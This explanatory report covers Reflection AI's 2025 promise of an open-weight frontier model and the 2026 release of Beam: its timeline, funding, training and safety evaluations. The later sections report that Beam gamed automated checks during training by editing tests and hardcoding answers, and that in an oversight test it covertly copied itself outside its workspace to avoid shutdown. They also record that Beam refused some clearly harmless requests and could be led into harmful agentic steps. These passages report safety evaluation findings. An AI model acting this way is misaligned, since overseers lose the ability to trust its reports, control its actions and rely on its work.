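# Reflection AI's first open-weight frontier model: what was promised, when it shipped and how it compares

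## What Reflection AI promised in October 2025 and how to test it

Reflection AI is an American company that develops large language models. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded it in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind, where Laskin had led reward modelling for the Gemini models and Antonoglou had helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 (Çıtak, 2025, *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant*). The company has no connection with Reflection 70B, a 2024 model from another firm. In October 2025, Reflection AI raised $2 billion and said it would train a very large model and let the public download it. It released the model, Beam, in October 2026.

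This was a change of plan. When the company introduced itself in March 2025, in Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), it planned to build a "superintelligent autonomous coding system" and then extend the method to other work done on a computer. Its first product, Asimov, followed in July 2025 as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) that helps engineers understand large company codebases. Releasing models to the public was not yet part of the pitch. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that interviewed Antonoglou, points out that the investor Lightspeed's announcement of its backing in spring 2025 did not mention openness.

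### Some terms

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without going through the company that trained it.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge body of text through the model as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful behaviour more likely. "Things that it gets right, it should just do more of," Antonoglou tells Kosner in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile that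 the investment firm Sequoia published about a company it has invested in. The method works best where success is easy to score, as in a game of Go, which has a winner, or a program, which either passes its tests or fails them. Most office work has no such clear measure of success.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Much of the network in such a model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it takes up, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token, largely determine how much computation each token requires. A developer can make the total very large and still keep the computation per token fairly low, so comparing models on only one of these numbers can mislead.

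Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters are available to the public. Organisations can train such a model further on their own data and run it on machines they control, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A strictly "open source" model also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the developer made it and, in principle, reproduce it. Turing Post cites the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 as fully open, and Meta and the French company Mistral as developers that have released only weights. Press reports often call Reflection's plan "open source" when they mean open-weight.

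### The announcement

Reflection published its announcement on its website and on X on 9 October 2025. The opening lines, which Çıtak reproduces, promised "frontier open intelligence accessible to all" and said the company already had a team, a training system and $2 billion. The funding round valued Reflection at $8 billion, up from $545 million in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). The investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed, DST, Citi, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and 1789 Capital. SiliconANGLE and WSGR, the law firm that advised Reflection on the deal, say Nvidia led the round, but Turing Post lists the lead investor as undisclosed. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) later put Nvidia's investment in Reflection at $800 million.

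Reflection's main technical claim was that it had built a platform for pretraining and reinforcement learning that could train massive mixture-of-experts models "at frontier scale", something "once thought possible only inside the world's top labs". It said the approach had worked on autonomous coding and that it would now apply it to agents in general. Nobody outside the company could check these claims, since Reflection had not yet released a model of its own.

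Most of the concrete details come from an interview that Laskin gave to TechCrunch, which The American Bazaar summarised. Reflection had about 60 people and had secured a compute cluster, a large set of linked chips for training. The first model would be largely text-based, with other kinds of input to follow, and would be trained on "tens of trillions of tokens". According to the same summary, the company would spend the new money on the computing power it needed to train its models, so "secured" probably doesn't mean that it already had every chip it needed.

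The coverage has two versions of the release date. Çıtak and eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* (2025) say only that the model would come "next year", and Open Source For You's *Reflection AI Secures $2B To Challenge OpenAI, Anthropic, And DeepSeek* says "in 2026". The American Bazaar has both versions. In its passage about tokens, Reflection "hopes to release" a frontier language model next year; later, in the passage about the money, it is "aiming to release" the first of its new models early next year. The two versions are compatible, and the more specific one puts the target in early 2026. "Hopes" and "aiming" describe a target rather than a firm commitment, and both are a reporter's paraphrase of Laskin. The parts of the company's own post that the press quoted contain no date.

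Laskin was clearer about what "open" would mean. Reflection would publish the weights for public use but keep its datasets and full training pipelines largely to itself. According to Open Source For You's account of the interview, he reasoned that the weights matter most because anyone can experiment with them, while only a handful of companies could use the training infrastructure. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the weights are little help to a researcher who wants to know what text went into a model or whether test questions leaked into it. The American Bazaar and Çıtak both report that the training stack would be open for all, which contradicts what Laskin said. They probably misread the opening of the post, which describes the intelligence as "accessible to all" and mentions the training stack only in the next sentence, as something the company had built.

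Reflection discussed safety only in general terms. Adhimi's *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence* quotes the company's view that the answer is not "security through obscurity" but "rigorous science conducted in the open", and reports that it was investing in evaluation, security research and standards for responsible deployment. In the passages the press reported, Reflection named no specific test, outside evaluator or level of risk that would stop a release.

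That is not much for an open-weight developer, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Policy proposals differ on how much this should matter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, recommends tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment deciding how open each model should be. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* takes a position closer to Reflection's, arguing that safety may depend on letting more people probe and strengthen the models. A developer can follow both by testing a model before releasing it. A later job advertisement for a safety researcher at Reflection, B Capital's *Member of Technical Staff*, describes roughly that approach, with checks against the company's risk thresholds before a model ships and testing by outside evaluators and government safety institutes. But the October announcement set no such standard,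 so it provides no definite safety test for the model to pass or fail.

### Why DeepSeek and Qwen

Earlier in 2025, *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek* (McLaughlin, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas) reported that the company was raising money to compete with DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. By October, Laskin was talking mainly about China. He called DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family, "our wake-up call", and said that if Americans did nothing, "the global standard of intelligence will be built by someone else".

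Reflection had a practical reason, as well as a geopolitical one, to train its own base model. Its speciality was reinforcement learning, which needs a strong pretrained model to start from. Antonoglou told Turing Post that Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model of 2025, was not particularly strong, and that the West had no open base model good enough for reinforcement learning at scale. The strong open models were Chinese. Kosner writes that a company selling to governments and regulated businesses "could not credibly ship a Chinese base model", which left Reflection to pretrain its own. Kosner wrote this for an investor and well after the event, so the account may make the decision look simpler than it was, though it agrees with what Antonoglou said.

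Why would a bank or a ministry turn down a good model that costs nothing to download? The sources give several reasons:

- Law and compliance. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a machine-made summary of another Laskin interview that gets some names wrong, lists legal exposure, compliance risk and doubts about where the training data came from. eWeek likewise reports that businesses and governments often steer clear of Chinese models over possible legal complications.
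- Hidden behaviour. Laskin raises the risk that a state could train deceptive behaviour into the weights.
- Dependence on Chinese hardware. Kosner cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that DeepSeek had designed its V4 model partly around Huawei's chips. On this argument, a customer who adopts the model is also adopting somebody else's chip roadmap.

These reasons are not equally strong. The common worry that private data will end up in China mostly doesn't apply when a customer runs the weights on its own machines, even if the model is Qwen. Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because inspecting weights is a poor way to find it. An American model could have hidden behaviour too, but American courts and regulators can reach its developer. For many buyers the legal reason is probably enough on its own, because they can't use a model their lawyers reject, however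 well it scores on benchmarks. According to TBPN Digest, this is also why Reflection thought a permissively licensed American model would find customers even if it were only about as capable as the Chinese ones.

The gap was narrower than the slogans suggested. OpenAI had released open-weight models two months before the announcement, as described in its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), and Ai2 had published a fully open OLMo model in March. Reflection and its backers said there was no American open model near the frontier (close to the best models available) and no company whose main business was building one.

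David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, welcomed the announcement. So did Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download open models, but he said the challenge would now be to show a "high velocity of sharing", as quoted by remio. That is a harder standard than any Reflection had set for itself, because a single good release would not meet it. By comparison, Turing Post describes Chinese labs as releasing new models every month and sometimes every week.

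### Five tests

The promise was loose in places, so each test needs a reading of the words as well as a pass mark.

1. Date. The weights should have been available for public download by the end of March 2026, the ordinary meaning of "early" in the year. On the looser wording, "next year", any date up to 31 December 2026 would do. An announcement, a waitlist or access through the company's own servers does not count on either reading, because what Reflection promised was a model that people could download.

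2. Amount of training data. "Tens of trillions" of tokens means at least 20 trillion, and the natural reading is that this refers to pretraining. Outsiders cannot count the tokens by examining the weights, so passing depends on the company publishing a figure. It would help to know how much of the total was repeated or machine-generated text, but Laskin did not promise to say.

3. Frontier scale. This is the vaguest of the five. The company used the phrase of its training platform and gave no number of parameters. A reasonable pass is a model about as large, in total parameters and in the computation that went into training it, as the leading DeepSeek and Qwen models of October 2025. A stricter version takes the largest open models at the time of release, and by then the bar had moved a long way: Tunguz (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and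 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8, both from July 2026. Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines that came out the same month, has 975 billion. Size is all that this test covers. A very large model can still be a poor one.

4. Openness. Anyone should be able to download the full weights, change them and use them commercially, under a licence with no serious restrictions. Keeping the datasets and the training pipeline private is not a failure, since Laskin said in advance that Reflection would do so. By 2026, according to Kosner, the company had also committed itself to publishing its research and open-sourcing its deployment software. Those are later promises, and anything it delivered on them goes beyond the one made in October.

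5. Standing against other open models. The wording here got more ambitious over time. The October post spoke of models so capable that they would become "the obvious choice for users and developers worldwide", while the plan in TBPN Digest's summary needed only comparable capability. In early 2026 Antonoglou went further and told Heath (2026), in *Inside Reflection*, that he hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world". For the October promise, the fair pass mark is rough parity with the DeepSeek and Qwen models available on the day of release, measured by people outside the company on the same tasks. Coding and other agentic tasks should weigh most, as those were what Reflection said it was building for. It should also match or beat the best American open model of the time, because a buyer who has ruled out Chinese models will be choosing among those.

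## When the model was due and when it arrived

Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) and *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release that day. If "early 2026" ended on 31 March, the weights came 199 days late. On that reading, Reflection had allowed itself less than six months from the announcement on 9 October 2025, and it took 372 days. It met the looser deadline, "next year", with 76 days to spare.

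### From the announcement to the weights

In the timeline, anything attributed to Reflection was said or done by the company or its founders. The rest comes from named reporters and forecasters.

- 9 October 2025: Reflection announced its $2 billion round, and Laskin gave early 2026 as the target for a first model.
- January 2026: Antonoglou told Heath, in an interview in Davos, that Reflection planned to release its model later in the year. Heath published the interview on 4 February.
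- March 2026: Reflection raised roughly $2.5 billion more at a valuation of $25 billion, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies.
- April 2026: Laskin gave CNBC the $25 billion figure himself, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.
- May 2026: Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. It had not yet released one.
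- 22 June 2026: Reflection announced that it would rent Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, citing CNBC, puts the value at about $6.3 billion.
- 14 July 2026: Reflection said it had signed a deal worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius, according to Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs over $1 billion computing deal with Nebius* (2026). FutureSearch reports that Antonoglou was still promising the model for later in the year that month.
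- 4 August 2026: The Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to the two sources behind Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).
- 5 October 2026: Reflection unveiled Beam and said the weights would follow later that month. Until then, selected users could try an early version through a waitlist, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*.
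- 10 October 2026: The Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it.
- 16 October 2026: Reflection published the weights on Hugging Face.

Reflection loosened its target in the January Davos interview, about ten weeks before the original one ran out at the end of March. "Later this year" could in principle still have meant March, but by July it obviously couldn't. Beam met the later guidance, so anyone who judged Reflection only by what it said in 2026 would call the model punctual, which is a good reason to hold a developer to its first date as well as its latest one.

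### The new money and the new chips

The details of the March funding round are less certain than those of the October one. FutureSearch treats the March round as complete and notes that it got so little coverage that Wikipedia still listed the October round as the latest. But *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, a Chinese financial news report by 杨 from 22 June, describes Reflection as in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation. The valuation is fairly reliable, since Laskin quoted it himself, but the month the money arrived is less certain. FutureSearch puts Reflection's total funding since its founding at about $4.6 billion.

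Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 to the end of 2029. The 42 payments add up to the $6.3 billion in the headlines. All the money Reflection had raised would cover about 31 of them, even if it spent nothing on staff. But Constantin reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection is committed to only about six months' rent, or $900 million.

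The Nebius deal also runs to 2029 and supplies GB300 chips, according to 金融界's *又一产业链硬核证据反击“AI算力过剩论* (2026). Nvidia gains from both deals as an investor in Reflection and as the maker of the chips Reflection rents.

### Why it was late

Reporters quote Reflection on why it wanted more chips but not on why it missed its first release date, so any explanation for the delay is partly guesswork. The most natural guess is a shortage of chips.

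Reflection said that it used GB300s to pretrain Beam in under four weeks and then to run reinforcement learning for another four, about eight weeks of training in total. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the SpaceX deal gave Reflection immediate use of GB300s at Colossus 2. Both runs would fit in the 15 weeks between 22 June and the unveiling on 5 October, leaving about seven weeks for preparation and testing.

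The type of chip and the dates suggest that Reflection trained Beam at Colossus 2, but this is only an inference. Reflection could have done the pretraining earlier on other machines and used the new capacity only for reinforcement learning. eWeek also reported that Reflection already had a cluster secured in October 2025, which is some evidence against a chip shortage. Either that cluster was too small or came too late for this model, or chips were not the main problem.

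If the training runs took only eight weeks, they can account for less than a third of the 199-day delay. Most of the delay must have come from earlier steps, such as waiting for hardware, collecting and cleaning data, building the training software, running smaller experiments and hiring. Reflection had never released a pretrained model of its own, and, according to FutureSearch, its staff had nearly quadrupled to about 230 by July. Such a company could easily underestimate the work. Optimism fits the known facts about as well as a chip shortage does, and both may have contributed.

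Safety testing probably explains little of the delay. Constantin reports that Beam was still undergoing final red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and evaluations when Reflection unveiled it. Reflection released the weights eleven days later. Some testing must also have happened before the unveiling, but it would have had to take months to explain much of the delay.

Government review explains even less of the delay. President Trump signed the executive order behind the review on 2 June 2026, two months after the early-2026 date passed, and the review was voluntary. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the review would concentrate on the cybersecurity risks of top-tier models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would leave out open-weight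 models, a category that includes Beam, according to the same sources.

Reuters reports that the exemption covers open-weight models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering those made by US companies. Beam qualifies either way. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an exempt model might still face review later if its capabilities increased sharply. These accounts all rely on anonymous sources because the White House chose not to publish the framework. The exemption at most removed a worry about the autumn release, and it cannot have caused the spring release to slip.

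### A forecast made in August

By August 2026, the first release date had long passed and Reflection had still not released the model. FutureSearch estimated the probability, for each date, that Reflection would have publicly released the weights of its "flagship frontier open-weight language model" by then.

| Chance that the weights would be out | By this date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 October 2026 |
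| 25% | 25 November 2026 |
| 50% | 25 January 2027 |
| 75% | 15 May 2027 |
| 90% | 25 October 2027 |

The middle row is the median date, which FutureSearch thought Reflection was as likely to beat as to miss. Interpolating between the rows gives about a 40% chance of a release by the end of 2026, so FutureSearch thought Reflection was somewhat more likely than not to miss its "later this year" guidance as well.

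FutureSearch leaned toward a late release for several reasons. Reflection had missed one target and replaced it with a vaguer one, and Reflection's Hugging Face page held no models of its own. The SpaceX capacity had only come online in June, and FutureSearch argued that "nobody compresses a frontier pretraining run plus post-training into a quarter" (post-training is everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). It also allowed time for safety evaluations and considered a report in The Information that Reflection planned a first model in 2026 and a larger one in early 2027. A small early release would not have settled a question about the flagship.

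Reflection was also under pressure to ship. It was spending heavily and had to justify a $25 billion valuation and meet commitments to government customers, while rivals such as Alibaba's Qwen team and Nvidia were releasing models. FutureSearch also counted the White House exemption as a help, but it overstated the obstacle that had been removed by describing the review as mandatory.

Reflection released Beam on 16 October, one day after the forecast's 10% date and 101 days before its median. A single result can't show whether the probabilities were well judged, because about one in ten releases should come that early even when they are.

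One of FutureSearch's reasons, the claim about the quarter, looks weak in hindsight. Reflection's two main runs took about eight weeks, well under a quarter. If they ran on the SpaceX chips, the company did roughly what FutureSearch thought nobody could do. If pretraining happened earlier on other hardware, FutureSearch was wrong to treat the June arrival of those chips as the start of training. Either way, the forecast would have been too late. The argument may have been sound for a larger model, since a run with more parameters and more data takes longer on the same number of chips.

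Outsiders in August could see that Reflection had missed earlier dates, which was a reason to distrust the next one. But they had very little evidence of how close the model was to completion, because a developer a few weeks from finishing looks much the same from outside as one a year away.

### Whether Beam is the promised model

FutureSearch updated its page after the release and now calls Beam the flagship, which settles the question it had posed. The Information's account gives some reason to doubt that label, because if Reflection does plan a larger model for early 2027, Beam looks like the first of two. Antonoglou also described Beam in a way that companies don't usually describe a flagship. In his interview with Marshall, he compared it with "workhorse" or "flash" models, the fast, mid-sized ones that developers such as DeepSeek release for everyday use.

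This matters less for the date test than it may seem. As reported, Laskin promised in October 2025 only a first model at the frontier, not a flagship or the largest model Reflection would build. Beam is Reflection's first model, so its release date is the right one to use. The other tests cover whether it was big enough or good enough to count as "frontier".

Antonoglou said in Davos that he hoped Reflection would release the most powerful open-weight model in the world in 2026. Beam does not fulfil that hope, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 is ahead of it by Reflection's own figures. If Reflection now hopes to reach that goal with its larger model, the target has slipped into 2027. The August forecast could then be read as applying to the larger model, and its median of 25 January 2027 might turn out to be about right.

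### Nvidia's talks with Reflection

*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from 10 October, five days after the unveiling and before the weights were out. People with direct knowledge of the talks told the newspaper that Nvidia might buy Reflection outright, raise its stake or supply it with more chips. Nvidia might also hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company, an arrangement known as an acqui-hire, which could avoid a lengthy regulatory review. Constantin's article gives 5 October as Beam's release date, but on that day outsiders could only join a waitlist.

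Bloomberg gave a more modest account, citing a source who spoke of a larger investment or an offer of computing power and said the two sides had not agreed on terms.

An acqui-hire would carry some legal risk for Nvidia. The Justice Department was already investigating whether Nvidia had structured an earlier licensing deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust review. Nvidia had also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

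A takeover could affect the rest of Reflection's plans more than it affects Beam. Anyone who has downloaded Beam's weights can keep using them under their licence, even if the company changes hands. The larger model's future is less certain, because Nvidia already has an open-weight family, Nemotron, and might not want two. The Financial Times said that an agreement could come within weeks but that the talks could also fail. Its report and Bloomberg's both date from 10 October, so they don't show whether Nvidia and Reflection had agreed anything by December.

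## What the release contained and how Beam was trained

Reflection released Beam's weights in October 2026. In November it published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of how it made the model. Outsiders can check Beam's size and design by downloading the weights, but they cannot check the company's claims about the data, the chips or the length of the training runs. The report does include a fair number of unflattering details, which makes those claims more credible.

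### The model

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. In 49 of its 52 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and the experts hold about 98% of the parameters. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others are barely used, so Reflection kept adjusting the router during pretraining. By the end, the busiest expert in a layer handled about 4% more than an even share.

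Five of every six layers relate each token only to the 512 tokens around it, while the sixth relates it to the whole text. This reduces the memory needed for long inputs.

Turing Post describes Beam as a text-only model with a context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, of one million tokens. Reflection gives the same figure, but it trained Beam on texts of at most 512,000 tokens, so the model's performance on longer inputs depends on how well it generalises from shorter ones. Reflection then found that Beam still did well at one million tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs.

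### Pretraining

Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The company's failure statistics for the run cover 21.9 days, which is probably how long it lasted. The model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, many of them repeats.

| Kind of text | Different tokens (trillions) | Tokens trained on (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 8.3 | 35% | 1.5 |
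| Code | 3.6 | 8.4 | 35% | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 5.7 | 24% | 2.1 |
| Web in other languages | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5% | 0.7 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Total | 13.7 | 23.8 | 100% | 1.7 |

Beam reaches the promised "tens of trillions" of training tokens only if repeats count. Reflection deliberately repeated its best text to give the model more exposure to it. The company cut its English web collection from about 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion by removing duplicates, applying simple rules and scoring the remaining pages for quality. To keep test questions out of the training data, it removed any document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. This catches copied questions but can miss reworded ones.

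Before the main run, Reflection tested each proposed change to the training recipe on a series of smaller models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It fitted a curve, L = aC^b + c, to the existing recipe's results, where C is the computation used in training and L is the model's prediction error. It used the curve to estimate how much computation the existing recipe would have needed to match the new recipe's error, then divided that by the computation the new recipe used. A ratio above 1 meant the change helped, though Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise. For example, sorting web pages with its own quality classifier gave a ratio of 1.35 against a widely used open classifier.

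Work like this has to come before the main run and probably accounts for part of Beam's delay. Several power failures also shut down all of Reflection's chips.

### How much computation pretraining took

A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a pretraining run at six operations per active parameter per token. About two of the six go on producing a prediction and the other four on working out how to adjust the weights. For Beam this gives:

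6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The formula leaves out some of the computation for relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also excludes all the smaller experimental models and everything after pretraining. The next training stage, on 950 billion tokens, would add about 4% by the same formula. Reinforcement learning, a much bigger omission, used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 294,000 chip-days, compared with about 135,000 for pretraining if that took 21.9 days. The ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining is probably lower in operations than in chip-days, because chips generating text are idle much of the time while data is fetched from memory.

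Beam's training compute, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is "frontier scale" if the standard is DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's leading models in October 2025. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which also comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Laskin had called that model family a wake-up call. Beam has fewer total parameters, 501 billion against 671 billion.

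By October 2026 the largest open models were well beyond that. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so even on the same number of tokens its pretraining would have taken more than four times as much computation as Beam's. Reflection reports that it is already training a larger model, so Beam is the first of a series.

### Midtraining and reinforcement learning

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Reflection trained Beam on more specialised data to prepare it for agentic tasks, a stage called midtraining. The first part used 850 billion tokens, with 45% of the mixture devoted to coding skills and 30% to science and mathematics. The second used 100 billion tokens to extend the context window.

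Much of the midtraining data was synthetic. Reflection used "many different open source models" to turn licensed or public material, such as textbooks, papers and code repositories, into exercises, worked solutions and tutorials, and then to check the results. Reflection doesn't name those models in its account of midtraining. The omission is awkward because the company is selling an alternative to Chinese models, and some of the unnamed models may be Chinese.

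For reinforcement learning, Reflection narrowed a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million that were hard and had reliable automatic checks. Beam attempted each task several times, and Reflection compared each attempt with the others on the same task. Over four weeks, Beam made more than 100 million attempts, or rollouts. Reflection believes this was one of the largest such runs by any open lab.

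Half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but in roughly one training step out of five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest would have left thousands of chips idle, so Reflection kept updating the weights while about 110,000 attempts were in progress. A long attempt could begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one.

Beam also found ways to pass the automatic checks without solving the task, a problem known as reward hacking. A coding model can edit the tests, for example, or write the expected answers into the program. Reflection had another model review coding and command-line solutions that had passed, and gave no credit for those the reviewer judged to be cheating. Reflection updated the reviewer's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat.

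Reflection also trained a second model for safety, and finally merged the two. During the merge, Beam produced its own answers and learned to imitate how its two teacher models would have continued them. Midtraining and merging took time beyond the two main training runs, which makes it a little less likely that all the training happened on SpaceX's chips.

### The penalty on unnecessary tokens

Marshall reports that Reflection's main selling point for Beam is that it finishes tasks in far fewer tokens than other models of its size. Beam learned to do this during reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on length as well as success.

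The simplest such reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a small amount for every token. This can teach the model to give up on hard problems, which are the ones where it most needs to learn. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a serious attempt uses enough tokens to lose 0.2 points. Trying then earns an average of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points, while giving up at once loses almost nothing.

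Reflection gave Beam an effort setting with each task. The setting fixed a token budget, and an attempt that used up the budget ended without credit for a correct answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the length penalty in two slightly different ways. One passage describes a linear penalty on length, and another describes a penalty on unnecessary tokens "beyond a per-effort budget". If the second description is exact, giving up early doesn't reduce the penalty as long as the model is within its budget, which largely removes the incentive to give up. If the first is exact, some of that incentive remains, because the penalty also applied to failed attempts.

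The choice of tasks probably helped. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ only in length, so the shortest failure scores best. Reflection filtered out tasks that Beam failed every time or nearly every time, which removed many of the cases in which giving up would have been rewarded.

There is some evidence that it worked. A model that had learned to give up would have gained little from a higher effort setting, but the finished agentic model kept improving on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, as Reflection raised the setting to its maximum of 512. It solved 41% of the tasks at that setting, compared with 35% for a version from about four-fifths of the way through the run.

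### What Reflection released and what it kept

The release included:

- Beam's weights in three number formats. The original, BF16, takes up 934 GiB. FP8 stores most of the numbers in half the space and comes to 469 GiB, and NVFP4, which shrinks the experts further, to about 274 GiB. In Reflection's tests the FP8 version kept 99.9% of the original's median benchmark score and the NVFP4 version 99.0%.
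- A drafter, a small model with 1.93 billion parameters that guesses several tokens ahead. Beam then checks the guesses all at once, which makes it generate text roughly two to three times as fast.
- The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a reference implementation, the code that shows how to run the model.
- Recipes for post-training, as Deutscher reports.
- Mirror, a command-line harness, meaning the software that runs Beam as an agent and connects it to tools.

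The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices. Reflection also has a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 itself doesn't limit what people use the model for. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because most people will have to rent a server to run Beam. Reflection ran even the compressed versions on four Nvidia B300 chips to get the full context window, and the original needs eight.

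Reflection describes the sources and filters for its training data at length, but it did not publish the 13.7 trillion tokens or the pool of nearly one million reinforcement learning tasks, some of which it bought from vendors. The software that extracted text from web pages is also proprietary.

This matches the company's 2025 plan to use the private data and pipelines to help sell services to businesses and governments, as Particle News described it. The recipes and technical report go somewhat further than that plan. But Laskin had cited where the data came from as a reason to trust Reflection over its Chinese rivals. Customers can now read a careful description of the data's origins but can't inspect the data itself. At the unveiling, according to Constantin, Laskin said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". A company that downloads Beam owns a working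 copy but could not rebuild the model from what Reflection has published.

### Safety training and in-house tests

Reflection taught the second model when to refuse by training it on harmful requests, attempts to trick it, and harmless requests that look dangerous. This model started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the agentic one. Training the two separately let Reflection work on refusals without disturbing the main run, and merging them put the safety behaviour into Beam's weights. This matters for an open model because users can leave out a separate safety filter. They can still retrain the weights to refuse less, but that takes more work.

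Reflection tested the result mainly with its own Iris Safety Evaluations, which cover 15 kinds of harm with 100 human-written conversations each. Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests or steered them towards something safe, the highest average among the open models compared. It complied with 81.5% of harmless requests. Many of these were deliberately borderline, but Beam also failed to help with about 12% of the clearly harmless ones. On a sample of 100,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, it answered 94.7%, about the same as other models, so most users will rarely notice these refusals.

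Beam did less well on other tests. In the Iris conversations about biological weapons, it refused or deflected 83.3% of harmful requests. On BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it refused only 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, though that was the second-highest rate among 13 models.

Beam also did worse as an agent. A simulated malicious user got it to take harmful steps in 14.5% of trials, compared with 7.0% for Kimi K3 and 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This result arguably matters more than the 88.9%, since Reflection built Beam for agentic work.

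Reflection's Open Safety Framework covers four categories of severe risk: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four, meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since an attacker who can't get Beam can download Kimi K3. But the standard for each release then depends on earlier releases. If every developer uses this comparison, models can become more dangerous overall without any one of them failing the test.

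Beam answered 61% of questions correctly on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. It ranked first of 13 models, but all of them beat the reference score and four others were within a point of Beam, so Reflection judged that Beam's knowledge was not new. The company also ran a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. Reflection concedes that the trial was too small to be statistically significant.

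The loss-of-control rating is harder to accept. Reflection ran Beam through 16 simulated scenarios, about 20 times each, to see whether it would escape oversight if given the chance. It never resisted shutdown or disabled monitoring. But in one scenario, where Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace and did not disclose this. It usually acknowledged beforehand that the copying was against the rules. Reflection reports a rate of 0.3 for the group of three scenarios that includes this one and attributes all of it to this one, so Beam must have done it in most of the usable runs. The company calls its rates low and points out that Beam was trying to finish the task rather than save itself. That is somewhat reassuring about Beam's motives, but an operator would still have to deal with an unauthorised copy.

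### Outside testers and the vending business

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and replace a faulty version. Reflection gave up those options for every downloaded copy of Beam when it released the weights on 16 October, so it had to rely much more on testing the model beforehand.

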